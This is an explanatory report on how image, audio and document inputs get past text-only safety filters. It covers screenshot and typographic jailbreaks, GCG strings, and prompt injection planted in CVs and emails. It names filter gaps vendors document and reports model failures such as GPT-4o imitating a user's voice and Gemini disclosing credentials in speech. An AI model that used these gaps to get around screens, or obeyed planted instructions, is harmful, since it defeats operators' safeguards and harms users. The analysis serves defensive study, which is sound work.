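# Image, audio and document inputs that slip past text-based safety screening

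## Where a text filter sits and what it cannot read

Safety screening checks what people send to an AI model, and what the model sends back, for content the operator wants to keep out, such as threats, sexual material, help with crimes and leaked personal data. Models learn in training to refuse some of this, but many operators also add separate software to screen for it, often a guard model, which is a second model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Input screening checks the request before or while the model processes it, and output screening checks the answer before or while the user receives it.

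A text filter can read everything sent to a chatbot that accepts only typed text. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they accept several forms of input, or modalities, such as text, photographs, speech, video and files. Filters have not always kept up. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) called existing guardrails "almost exclusively text-based". The paper came from FutureAGI, a company that had an interest in making that claim because it had its own multimodal guard model to promote. But *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), from a mostly academic team that was also presenting a guard model, similarly reported that most research on guard models covered a single modality or, at best, pairs of image and text. Where that is still the case, a photograph of a handwritten request may get through even if the filter would stop the same request when typed.

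### The path of a request

Suppose someone attaches a photo of a page to a chat and types a question about it. The application has to turn both the text and the image into a form that later software can use. Typed text needs almost no work. A PDF or Word file would go through a parser, a program that extracts text and structure from files. Pictures and recordings go to an encoder, which converts them into numbers. The input screen checks some part of this material and can stop the request. If it doesn't, the model writes an answer, the output screen checks it, and the user gets either the answer or a notice that the system has blocked it.

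Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a commercial product of this kind in six steps, including one inspection of the input and one of the output. The operator chooses whether to block a flagged message or only log the detection. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four places to screen. The additional two are for agents, which are models that act through other software. One check covers what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other covers what the tool returns. A web page or email that an agent opens by itself arrives as a tool's output, not through the upload box.

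In practice, the screen and the model can each receive their own copy of the request, although descriptions like these suggest a single path from user to model. Nothing guarantees that the two copies have the same contents.

### How pixels and sound get in

A model given a photographed page usually processes it without first converting it to text, so there is no intermediate text for a filter to check.

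A language model splits typed text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Pictures also reach the model as vectors. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard design of a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a projector converts them into the format used for text tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's text. The encoder starts by cutting the picture into small squares, or patches. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, it creates a vector for each patch, then adjusts the vectors in relation to one another so that they capture both local detail and the overall layout.

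*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, processes an image. It divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. It then averages neighbouring patches to form a 16 by 16 grid and passes the resulting 256 vectors to the language model. Each vector represents roughly a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which on a photographed note might contain half a word or a bit of the table underneath. In the small cybersecurity model described in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), 729 image vectors replace a marker in the typed text, and the language model consumes them "exactly like text tokens". Neither model converts the image into a string of characters that a text filter could check.

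Speech works in much the same way. The system in *OmniVinci* (2025) converts thirty seconds of audio into 3,000 short frames and then into 750 vectors, or 25 per second. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes an encoder with the same rate, which its developers built from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper normally produces transcripts, but here a small adapter passes the encoder's vectors straight into the language model without producing one. The encoder in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) also outputs vectors, at a lower rate of 6.25 per second.

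None of this applies to a voice assistant that runs speech recognition first and gives the model only the transcript, because a filter can read the same transcript.

### What the screen has to receive

A request includes everything the user typed, attached or said. The screen and the model may receive different versions of it, and the screen can work only if its version keeps everything that makes the model's version harmful.

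A harmless example shows why. Suppose an operator requires all answers to be in English, so an instruction to answer in French stands in for a harmful one. A user types "follow the note" and attaches a photograph of a note that reads "answer in French". A text filter on the chat box receives s(x), the three typed words. The model receives m(x), which consists of those three words and, in Gemma 3's case, 256 vectors from the photograph. If the note instead reads "keep it short", the request breaks no rule. m(x) changes, but s(x) does not.

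The filter receives the same input for both requests, so it can return only one verdict. Either it passes both and lets the French note through, or it blocks both and stops a harmless request. In general, if requests a and b have s(a) = s(b) but only a is harmful, any filter must be wrong about at least one of them. A larger model, more training data or a better prompt cannot help, because the filter's input does not contain the difference between the two requests.

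(Models do follow written words in pictures, by the way. Willison, a software developer whose writing on this subject comes up again below, passed on an example from October 2023 in which a user asked OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe an image. The image consisted of a sentence telling the model to stop describing it and say hello, and the model said hello.)

s(x) doesn't have to be a perfect copy of the input to meet the condition. It can leave out the colour of the paper and the lighting. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns words in an image into text, would give the filter "answer in French", which is enough for this request. OCR would not be enough for a photograph that is dangerous because of the scene it shows. If the screen gets text that the model never receives, this lets no extra harm through, though it may block harmless requests.

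The combination of parts can matter as well. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the typed words "I want to fly" next to a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is innocent alone, but together they may point to suicide. If one filter gets only the sentence and another gets only the picture, neither filter's input s(x) contains the combination that makes the request alarming.

One way to keep s(x) from missing information that the model has is to take s(x) from the model itself. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads the model's intermediate vectors and scores the risk at each position as the model processes the request and generates the answer. The guard therefore uses the model's representation of a photograph, not a separate one that could be worse. But it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from someone else will usually not have.

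### Three different failures

A harmful request can get past a screen because the screen never received the harmful part, received only a degraded version of it, or received everything and misclassified it. These failures look identical from outside, and people tend to blame the classifier for all three.

Vendors often document which inputs their filters don't screen. Microsoft applies Foundry's guardrails to the models that Azure sells, except for prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper. Google Cloud states that Model Armor does not support audio or video and does not screen images embedded in files. It also does not support prompts that combine text and an image in one request, such as "follow the note" sent with a photograph of the note. Operators who read this documentation can plan around the gaps, which they might not suspect if they saw only that a safety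 filter was switched on.

When the screen receives a degraded version of the input, the problem is harder to notice because the screen still returns a verdict. The standard example is transcribe-then-screen, in which the system turns speech into text and runs a text filter on the transcript. Avinash and colleagues call this "inherently lossy", since it removes tone of voice, emotion and background sounds, any of which may bear on whether a recording is threatening. OCR can misread a word. A screen and a model that open the same PDF with different parsers can extract different text, a mismatch known as a parser differential. Typed text can have a similar problem. Model Armor inspects each message separately and keeps no history, so it never checks the whole of a request that someone spreads over several turns, although the model receives all of it.

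Every classifier sometimes gives harmful text too low a score, even when it receives all the words. Better training or a lower threshold can help with this, but neither helps with input that never reaches the filter.

If a careful person could have spotted the harm from only what the filter received, the filter misjudged it. If not, the fault lies further upstream.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

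So far the harm has been somewhere in the request. That fits a jailbreak, in which the user words or formats a request to get an answer the model should refuse. It fits prompt injection less well, because there a third party plants instructions in material the user gives the model, and the user is the victim.

Willison, the developer who named the attack in 2022, insists on keeping the two separate in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025). He defines injection by concatenation, in which an application joins its own trusted instructions to somebody else's untrusted text and sends the result to the model as one prompt. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.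 David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so the hidden line may well work.

An instruction to approve a CV falls outside the content categories in Foundry, which are hate, sexual material, self-harm and violence. Willison's example is an email that tells a personal assistant program to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Microsoft uses a document with an instruction to announce on the company blog that its security has been breached. Each of these would be an ordinary request from somebody entitled to make it, such as a recruiter telling the system to approve a CV. The problem is who wrote the instruction, so a filter that checks every word for harmful content can pass it without making a mistake by its own standards. Willison warns that the same is true of products sold as prompt injection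 detectors whose makers trained them on jailbreaks.

This limits the s(x) condition. The photographed note could be the user's own, or a stranger's note that was on the wall when the user took a picture and asked what the room looked like. The note's vectors could be the same in both cases. To catch the stranger's instruction, a screen needs a record of which words came from the user and which came with the material, and m(x) may not contain one. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detector for both kinds of attack, partly addresses this by treating user prompts and third-party documents as separate inputs, with a separate list of attacks for each. This separation does not make detection reliable. David C is wary of any approach that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

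The two also overlap, as Willison grants. Someone can plant a jailbreak in a document.

### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well a screen does. Take an invented batch of 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged by the screen | Passed by the screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

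Recall is the share of harmful requests that the screen catches (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%).

Precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If the same 100 harmful requests are mixed into a total of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the same screen still catches 80. But it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 4,995, so precision drops to 1.6%. A test set that is half harmful can therefore make a screen look far more precise than it will be in daily use. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and Google Cloud advises against Model Armor's most sensitive setting for general content because it blocks too much harmless content.

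Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It usually describes the whole system. If the 100 harmful requests are all attacks, and the model refuses 12 of the 20 that pass the screen, then 8 succeed and the rate is 8%. A tester who counts every request that passes the screen as a success would report 20% for the same batch, so the rate means little unless the report defines success.

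Recall is also a less reliable guide to how a screen handles a determined attacker than to how it handles ordinary traffic. Willison considers 99% a failing grade in application security. If a screen catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from the ones that fail.

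## Reading text out of images before screening: OpenAI's GPT-4V, 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI was about to release GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to the general public. OpenAI had already trained the model to refuse many harmful typed requests, and it used separate classifiers to score text for harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report that accompanied the release, describes what the company did about harmful requests contained in images.

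OpenAI could hardly block every image containing words, because people wanted the model to read to them. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind and partially sighted people, had been testing GPT-4V since March. By September, its 16,000 test users were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. One user complained that the model had very confidently described an item that was not on a menu.

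### Jailbreaks in screenshots

Jailbreaks for ChatGPT typically used convoluted chains of reasoning to get the model to ignore its instructions. A developer can search typed messages for such reasoning. OpenAI warned that users could now put some of it in an image, as a screenshot of written instructions or a visual cue, which made text-based searching infeasible. "We must rely on the capability of the visual system itself," it wrote. The model would have to recognise the jailbreak in the image and refuse.

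Yet the same document describes a text-based check on pictures, which OpenAI added for images with harmful words written on them. Its example is a picture containing a plain question about how to build a bomb. The check works roughly like this:

1. The user uploads an image, usually with a typed message.
2. An OCR tool finds the characters in the image and outputs them as ordinary text.
3. OpenAI's moderation classifiers score that text for harmful content, as they would score typed text. The system also checks the typed message.
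4. If a score is too high, the system can step in. The model itself still works from the picture.

OpenAI did not publish the threshold, the name of the OCR tool or what happens after a high score.

In the example of the photographed note, OCR adds the note's words to s(x), so the filter can block "answer in French" and allow "keep it short".

OpenAI used both the OCR check and the model's own refusals, even though text-based searching was infeasible. Its only stated reason was to keep pictures from circumventing its text safeguards, but the two methods also catch different things. A moderation score measures whether text is about something harmful, so it suits a blunt question on a plain background. Only the model's own refusals can help with a jailbreak that contains pages of odd rules and role play but little harmful content to score, or with a visual cue that contains no characters at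 all.

However, a jailbreak written to persuade the model to ignore its rules may have no effect on the classifier, which follows no instructions and only returns a score. The company can also replace the classifier without retraining the model.

### Where OCR falls short

An OCR error is dangerous only when the model can read the text that the OCR tool gets wrong. Outside experts whom OpenAI hired to look for faults in GPT-4V found that it, too, could miss characters and sometimes merged two pieces of text that were close together in an image. As models get better at reading, they can read more of the text that an unchanged OCR tool cannot.

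Academic researchers tested the defence in 2023 and found that a standard OCR tool recognised about 89% of typographic test images (images whose message is written words). They judged the defence insufficient. The text filter also has to classify the recognised words correctly. If OCR produces readable text for 89% of harmful images, and the filter has the 80% recall of the invented screen in the last section, together they catch about 71% of those images.

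The check can also flag harmless requests. For example, a user might photograph a threatening letter and ask whether to take it to the police. OCR extracts the text accurately and the classifier correctly scores it as a threat, but the user didn't write it and needs help. A score on the extracted text alone can't distinguish this user from one who wants help writing such a letter. OpenAI published no false positive rate for the OCR check, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

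### What a 100% refusal rate can show

OpenAI converted what it called a comprehensive set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether images gave these attacks a new way to succeed. It also made screenshots of a refusal dataset, a collection of requests that the model should decline. On that dataset, the model and OpenAI's refusal system together met the company's internal target of a 100% refusal rate.

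That figure is for the two layers combined, and how much it shows depends on the number of screenshots tested. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Up to about 3% of similar requests might therefore get through if OpenAI tested 100 screenshots, or 0.03% if it tested 10,000. OpenAI published neither the number of screenshots nor the screenshots themselves, so outsiders can't calculate this upper limit or rerun the test.

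Even a very large set of test requests would cover only requests like those in it. Developers have had time to fix known jailbreaks, and a fixed list doesn't test what happens when an attacker changes approach after a refusal. A refusal rate also leaves out harmless requests, so a system that refused every screenshot, including menus and book pages, would score 100%.

Internal tests like these are still useful because a company can run the same set on successive versions and see whether it has fixed a known weakness. OpenAI published one such comparison, between an early version of GPT-4V and the launch version. Failing such a test is strong evidence of a problem, but passing it is weaker evidence of safety, particularly when the people who set the target also chose the questions.

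OpenAI reported that after extra training on combined text and images, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. Some of the remaining responses may have been useless to anyone with bad intentions, since a response can fail to refuse and still be wrong. The experts found the model's chemistry unreliable, for instance. OpenAI also measured whether the model refused in the right style, counting only short, concise refusals as correct. For illicit advice, that rate rose from 44.4% to 72.2%, but it measures style more than safety.

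### When the words and the picture are each harmless

OCR can't help when the dangerous part of a picture isn't writing. A photograph of a kitchen knife contains no text and looks harmless on its own, but if it replaces a verb in a typed question about a group of people, the question may be a request for help with murder. Neither a text filter, which receives only the incomplete sentence, nor an image filter, which receives only the photograph, has the whole request.

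One of the new risks OpenAI listed for multimodal models was text and images that are benign in isolation but harmful "in concert". To address it, OpenAI trained the model further with what it called image synonyms, pictures that can replace a word. It started from an existing set of harmful typed requests that the model should refuse. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each request, and OpenAI replaced each phrase with a picture from the web. Human reviewers checked that the meaning had survived and threw out poor examples. Finally, OpenAI varied the system messages, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, so that the model would learn to refuse under different instructions.

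The request means the same thing in either form, so the correct response is still to refuse. A model trained on enough of these pairs should learn to refuse based on what a request means, whether a word or a picture expresses it. OpenAI built its tests for self-harm, erotic and violent content in the same way, taking its text-only tests for GPT-4 and replacing words in each with up to two pictures.

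This method is limited because every example started as a harmful sentence, with a picture then replacing one of its phrases. In the earlier case of "I want to fly" and a person on a rooftop, the sentence is complete and the picture doesn't replace anything. A model trained on image synonyms might generalise to such cases, but a high score on tests built from the same kind of substitution wouldn't show that it had.

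OpenAI's work on what it called ungrounded inferences came closer to addressing harmful combinations of image and text. These inferences are conclusions about a person that the picture doesn't support, such as an answer to "What is this person's personality type?" typed next to a portrait. The portrait and the question are each complete and harmless on their own. The examples came from outside experts' attempts to get bad answers, with a further human review. After training, the model refused 100% of such requests in internal tests. This target is much narrower than harmful combinations in general, and the result has the same unknowns as the other 100% result.

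Symbols were harder to screen than text. The experts found that GPT-4V recognized the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but missed its adoption by hate groups in the United States. OCR finds no text in such an image, and the model can't base a refusal on a meaning it doesn't recognize.

For all these cases, OpenAI focused on the model itself. The screen received only text, either typed or extracted from images, so if the model missed what a picture and a sentence meant together, the screen could not catch it.

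### The same requests as text and as images, 2026

OpenAI's plan in 2023 depended on the model refusing a harmful request in a picture about as reliably as a typed one. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), three researchers at Cisco, tested this on four models in April 2026. They took 1,000 prompts that already used a jailbreak technique from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each model received every prompt once as typed text and several times as a picture of the same words, accompanied by a neutral typed instruction.

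The researchers define the modality gap as the attack success rate for images minus the rate for text. A negative gap means that attacks succeeded less often as images than as text.

| Model | Success as text | Best success as image | Modality gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | −25.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | −9.5 |
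| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 |

Showing the text as a picture worked no better than typing it on any of the four models, and much worse on GPT-4o and Claude. If anything, the image column overstates how well pictures work, because it gives each model's highest rate across several ways of displaying the text. By contrast, Balakrishnan and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, from 2024, in which typographic attacks raised the success rate from 5% to 77%, even where the underlying language model had had safety training.

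Some of the gap between GPT-4o's results on text and images comes from the kind of jailbreak in the test, so it doesn't show that the model is simply more careful with pictures. About 23% of the prompts used GCG, a method in which a program searches for strings of characters that push a model towards complying. On GPT-4o these succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images, which accounts for more than half of the model's gap. This is plausibly because such a string works only as an exact sequence of text tokens, and a picture of it reaches the model as something else. The more ordinary jailbreak prompts, which made up 58% of the set, succeeded on GPT-4o 10.1% of the time as text and 2.2% as images. That is still a large drop in proportion, but it accounts for much less of the gap.

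GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers and counted any with potentially useful information as a success, even one full of warnings. The absolute success rates would probably be lower if only complete answers counted. The researchers used one dataset, left out very long prompts, and tested only one plain style of image, so handwriting and cluttered photographs may give different results.

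The study ran the three commercial models (all except Qwen) with their guardrails turned off, which is its most important limitation for anyone designing a screen. It therefore measures how well the models refuse, not how well any filter works. In a product that filters only text, a picture has to get past only the model, not the filter that a typed request would also face.

A text filter can make image attacks more successful than typed ones. Suppose a filter stops 80% of typed attacks, independently of whether the model would refuse them. GPT-4o's success rate for text then falls from 35.6% to 7.1%, just below the 7.7% for images, which the filter doesn't check. The text rate falls to 9.3% for Claude, against 21.6% for images, and to 17% for Mistral, against 75.5%. The 80% is invented, and the result for GPT-4o depends on it, because the filter has to stop more than about 78% of typed attacks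 before images work better than text. The threshold is about 54% for Claude and 11% for Mistral. A better text filter gives attackers more reason to use images, even if the model handles images more cautiously than text.

### Image inputs in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI still tests harmful combinations of text and images, now using a standard set of disallowed requests. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the share of responses that were not unsafe was 0.981 for hate and 0.987 each for extremism, self-harm and erotic content. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called these tests saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them.

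In the August update to GPT-5.6, the main model, Sol, scored 0.986 for both hate and erotic content, 0.950 for extremism and 0.923 for self-harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The self-harm score means that about one response in 13 was unsafe. The smaller Luna model scored 0.909 for self-harm. OpenAI tested both models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way, and found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the model it replaced. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra generally did better than Sol on the image tests, apart from a drop on hate that was not statistically significant.

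These numbers can't be compared directly with the 97.2% of 2023 because they measure something else. In 2023 OpenAI counted refusals, while the newer metric also counts answers that help with a harmless part of the request without breaking the rules. The 97.2% was also for illicit advice, and OpenAI dropped its image tests for illicit requests and attack planning from the GPT-5.5 card, saying that its general tests of disallowed content measure those harms. It describes the general tests as difficult conversations based on real use but doesn't give the share that contain images, so it is impossible to tell whether a typed request for illicit advice and a photographed one now get the same treatment.

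Like the Cisco researchers, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations on the model without system-level safeguards. The vision sections of these three cards don't mention OCR or any other screen for images, so they don't show whether OpenAI still uses the 2023 check.

OpenAI has published more about screening for its image generator, which also edits images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a multimodal guard model that checks the text and images going into the generator, and then the finished image. OpenAI tested the system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The check on the prompt caught 77.2% of those 685, the check on the finished image caught 87.3%, and at least one of the two caught 96.1%. The combined figure is close to the 97.1% expected if the two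 checks had made their mistakes independently, so they mostly missed different images.

A portrait and a request to change the clothes can each look innocent even when the edit is abusive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists a combined analysis of input images and prompts to catch malicious edits, so a screen now does some of the work that OpenAI left to the model in 2023. In OpenAI's tests, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image that would have reached the user was 1.09% for the new GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 1.41% for the new GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 1.64% for version 2.0. Neither new model's rate was statistically significantly different from version 2.0's, and OpenAI had also improved other parts of the system, so the figures don't show how much the combined analysis helped.

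## Screening a transcript of speech: OpenAI's GPT-4o voice mode, 2024

A year after GPT-4V, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted speech, another kind of input that the company's text classifiers couldn't process. The model also replies in speech, and a single neural network processes all its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* came out in August 2024, when Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature for talking to the model, was still in a limited test release. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had been looking for faults since March. In the last phase, they held live conversations with the model through the iOS app.

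OpenAI screened speech by running its existing moderation model on a transcript, much as it had done with words in pictures. GPT-4o processes the audio directly, so its input may include words, voices or noises that the transcript leaves out.

### What each check reads

When someone asks a question aloud, the audio goes to GPT-4o, which starts producing a spoken reply. Speech recognition turns both the question and the reply into text, and the moderation model scores each transcript for harmful language. If either contains harmful language in certain high-severity categories, the system blocks the reply.

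OpenAI was stricter about erotic and violent speech, which it thought could be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing. It also built two checks for problems that a transcript can't show.

| Check | What it examines | When it blocks the reply |
|---|---|---|
| General moderation | Transcripts of the request and the reply | Harmful language in certain high-severity categories |
| Erotic and violent speech | Transcript of the request | Any erotic or violent language in the request |
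| Voice check | Audio of the reply | A voice other than the chosen preset |
| Music filter | Audio of the reply | Music |

OpenAI included the voice check because GPT-4o had, on rare occasions in testing, started imitating the user's voice. The transcript of such a reply would be the same as in the model's normal voice, so no text filter could have caught it. In OpenAI's internal tests, the voice check had 100% recall, and its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages.

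All four checks block the reply rather than the request, so GPT-4o can begin work before the transcript of the question is ready. This matters because the model responded in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. OpenAI says the voice check runs continuously while the model generates audio, but gives no timing for the transcript checks.

### Text tests read aloud

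To find out whether GPT-4o was as safe in speech as in text, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to audio with Voice Engine, its speech generator. It then transcribed the model's spoken answers and graded them with its usual text grader. About 5% of answers were unsafe in text and 7% in audio. The score for avoiding unnecessary refusals was 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio. OpenAI concluded that what the model had learned about refusing typed requests carried over to speech.

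These scores measure the model's behaviour, not the recall of the transcript filter. The test also began and ended as text, so it couldn't detect risks that existed only in the sound. OpenAI acknowledged much of this. Its synthetic voices might not represent real users, and the tests didn't cover differences in intonation, background noise or people talking over one another. A reply could also contain sound effects or a strange voice that its transcript wouldn't show.

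Later research on other models supports OpenAI's conclusion when the harm is in the words. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same harmful requests as text and as speech, in English and Chinese. Without jailbreaks, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio, a version of GPT-4o for developers, refused more than 91% of requests, and switching from text to speech made little difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in clean speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). Jailbreaks spread over several turns reduced refusals of text requests to below 15% for most models, while refusal rates for speech stayed somewhat higher.

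The main exception was requests to repeat, format or save a credential, such as an account number or a password-like key. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 23.9% of these tests when the input was text and in 77.7% when it was clean speech. A transcript filter could help here, since the secret would appear in the transcript.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, got a less reassuring result. They recorded volunteers reading harmful content and tested eight models on their benchmark, RedVox. Speech produced more unsafe or borderline answers than text did, with rates between 10% and 44% depending on the model. But their spoken requests combined a recording of the harmful part with a short typed question about it, whereas Wang and colleagues presented the whole request as either speech or text. About a third of the RedVox requests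 also concerned stereotypes, which drew many borderline answers. Either difference, or the use of real voices, could explain the disagreement.

Savoldi and colleagues had an automated grader read Whisper transcripts of the spoken requests, because graders that listen to audio currently perform worse. It is therefore still reasonable to screen an accurate transcript for harm expressed in words.

### Misheard words

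The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words that the software replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number spoken. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, put it at typically 8% to 12% for noisy speech. In their example, the software transcribes an order to transfer 1,000 as an order to transfer 100.

Word error rate counts a lost "the" the same as any other error, but a filter's result may depend on only one or two words. If the error rate is 10%, errors are spread evenly, and a request is recognisably harmful because of a single word, that word will be wrong in about one in ten transcripts of such requests. Transcription errors are less likely to hide the harm in a longer request that expresses it several times. Errors can also make harmless speech read like a threat, causing false positives.

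*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports that speech recognition turned a spoken "three five zero" into "three fifty" in tests of voice agents. A person would probably understand either, but a filter that looks for strings of digits, such as account numbers, could miss "three fifty". So transcripts may be least reliable for the credentials that models disclose more readily in speech.

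### Languages and accents

OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o's behaviour varied between speakers by generating requests in 27 English voices, based on people from a wide range of countries. It found no overall difference in when the model complied or refused. But this again tested only the model, and the speech recogniser that feeds the filter can do worse on some accents even if the model doesn't.

Wang and colleagues' preparation of their recordings gives some evidence that transcription is less reliable for some varieties of speech. They transcribed each synthetic clip with Whisper and discarded it if the word error rate exceeded 5%. This removed 6.8% of clips in Indian English and 9.2% in African English, against 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. Some of those clips may have been badly synthesised, so the figures don't isolate Whisper's mistakes. But discarding them means the finished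 benchmark leaves out the speech that a transcript filter would handle worst.

Differences between languages can be much larger. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu et al., 2026) describes a model that TikTok built to moderate video and live streams. Its transcription error rate averaged 13.5% across 18 languages but ranged from 4.7% for Italian to 45.5% for Arabic. Google's Gemma 4 E2B had a higher average error rate, 16.0%, but only 22.1% for Arabic, so an operator who chose between them by average would pick the worse model for Arabic speakers.

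In RedVox, models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in French, German, Italian and Spanish. A shortage of safety training in languages other than English, which Savoldi and colleagues also suggest as a cause, is a more likely explanation than poor transcription. The models received the audio itself, and recognition software handles all five languages well, with TikTok's model having error rates below 10% for each. For a language such as Arabic, an operator may have both a model that refuses less reliably and a filter that works from a poor transcript.

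Accents affected the models less than languages did. Savoldi and colleagues found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference between native and non-native speakers of English in five of the eight models. The largest effect was in OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which more often gave non-native speakers harmless answers to something they hadn't asked. Such an answer passes an output screen and counts as not unsafe, even though the model misunderstood the speaker.

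### Tone and speaker

Even a transcript with every word correct leaves out who is speaking and how. Mangla, an independent researcher, measured how much of this information survives using VoxParity, his benchmark of 183 imagined calls to voice agents in 14 sectors. Each scenario keeps the words fixed and changes only the sound, which nearly always changes the correct action. For example, a debtor offers to pay forty dollars and says it is all the money they have left until Friday. The agent should take the payment if the caller is calm, but start a hardship review if the caller is sobbing.

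Mangla transcribed the calls with a recent version of Whisper and checked whether the added sound left any trace in the text.

| What the sound adds | Calls with a trace in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Delivery, disfluency or a different speaker | 0 of 150 |
| A second voice | 1 of 36 |
| An environmental sound | 2 of 13 |
| Noise over an important word | 7 of 7 |

He checked the 150 calls in the first row for added fillers ("um") and repetitions. An ordinary transcript probably wouldn't show a sob or a child's voice anyway, because neither has a standard written form.

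These pairs of calls are real examples of the condition s(a) = s(b) from the first section, so a system that reads only an exact transcript cannot get both calls in a pair right. Mangla also tested a pipeline of Whisper and a text model on 130 scenarios, each with two versions that call for different actions. The pipeline got both versions right in 5% of scenarios, and only because Whisper transcribed the two recordings differently. The best of the 28 systems that hear audio got both right in 35%.

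VoxParity tests what an agent does, not what a harm filter flags. A typical moderation policy, for example, doesn't prohibit taking a payment from someone who is crying. One synthetic voice also spoke 298 of the 309 clips that Mangla scored. The results show that little besides words reaches the transcript, but how much that matters depends on the operator's rules.

The speaker's voice matters, for instance, to an operator that wants to treat children differently. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues used a child's voice to ask questions that would be fine from an adult, such as how to drill a hole in a wall. Before each question, they reminded the models that the speaker, the delivery and background sounds might matter. A good answer would mention that a child was asking and either add a warning or suggest getting an adult. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, while Gemini 3 Pro took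 the child into account in 39.5% of cases.

The models often recognised children's voices. When asked directly, Qwen3-Omni, an open model, correctly identified 90.0% of the children, but it took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of its ordinary answers. This weakens the case for relying on the model to catch what the transcript misses, as OpenAI did with pictures in 2023. If a child asks about power tools, the filter can't detect from the transcript that the speaker is a child, and the model probably can from the voice but answers anyway.

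Adding a written note that the speaker was a child raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 39.5% to 85.0%, so text can convey information about a speaker's voice if something adds it. Mangla found the same with voice agents. On the calls where sound mattered, a text-only model given an exact transcript and a description of the caller's delivery scored 0.76 out of 1, while no system that listened unaided scored above 0.57. But the descriptions came from the instructions he had used to generate the voices, so they were better than any software would produce from a recording. When he used software to tag the transcript with emotion and sounds, the gain was only about 0.06. AudioGuard screens the sound and transcript together, so it doesn't need everything put into words.

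### Sounds in the background

A transcript is supposed to contain speech, so recognition software tends to drop other sounds. In one VoxParity call, a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps behind them. The rules for energy suppliers require the agent to put the disconnection on hold. None of the 28 systems did so, and 20 scheduled the disconnection. Those 20 included three of the four best systems, even though all three had identified the monitor when asked.

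Sometimes the background sound is what needs screening. Wang and colleagues played models recordings such as a physics explanation over sexual sounds and asked whether the scene was appropriate. A text filter would receive only the explanation. Seven model variants judged 46.9% of the unsuitable recordings correctly, compared with 90.8% of recordings with the same speech over harmless sound.

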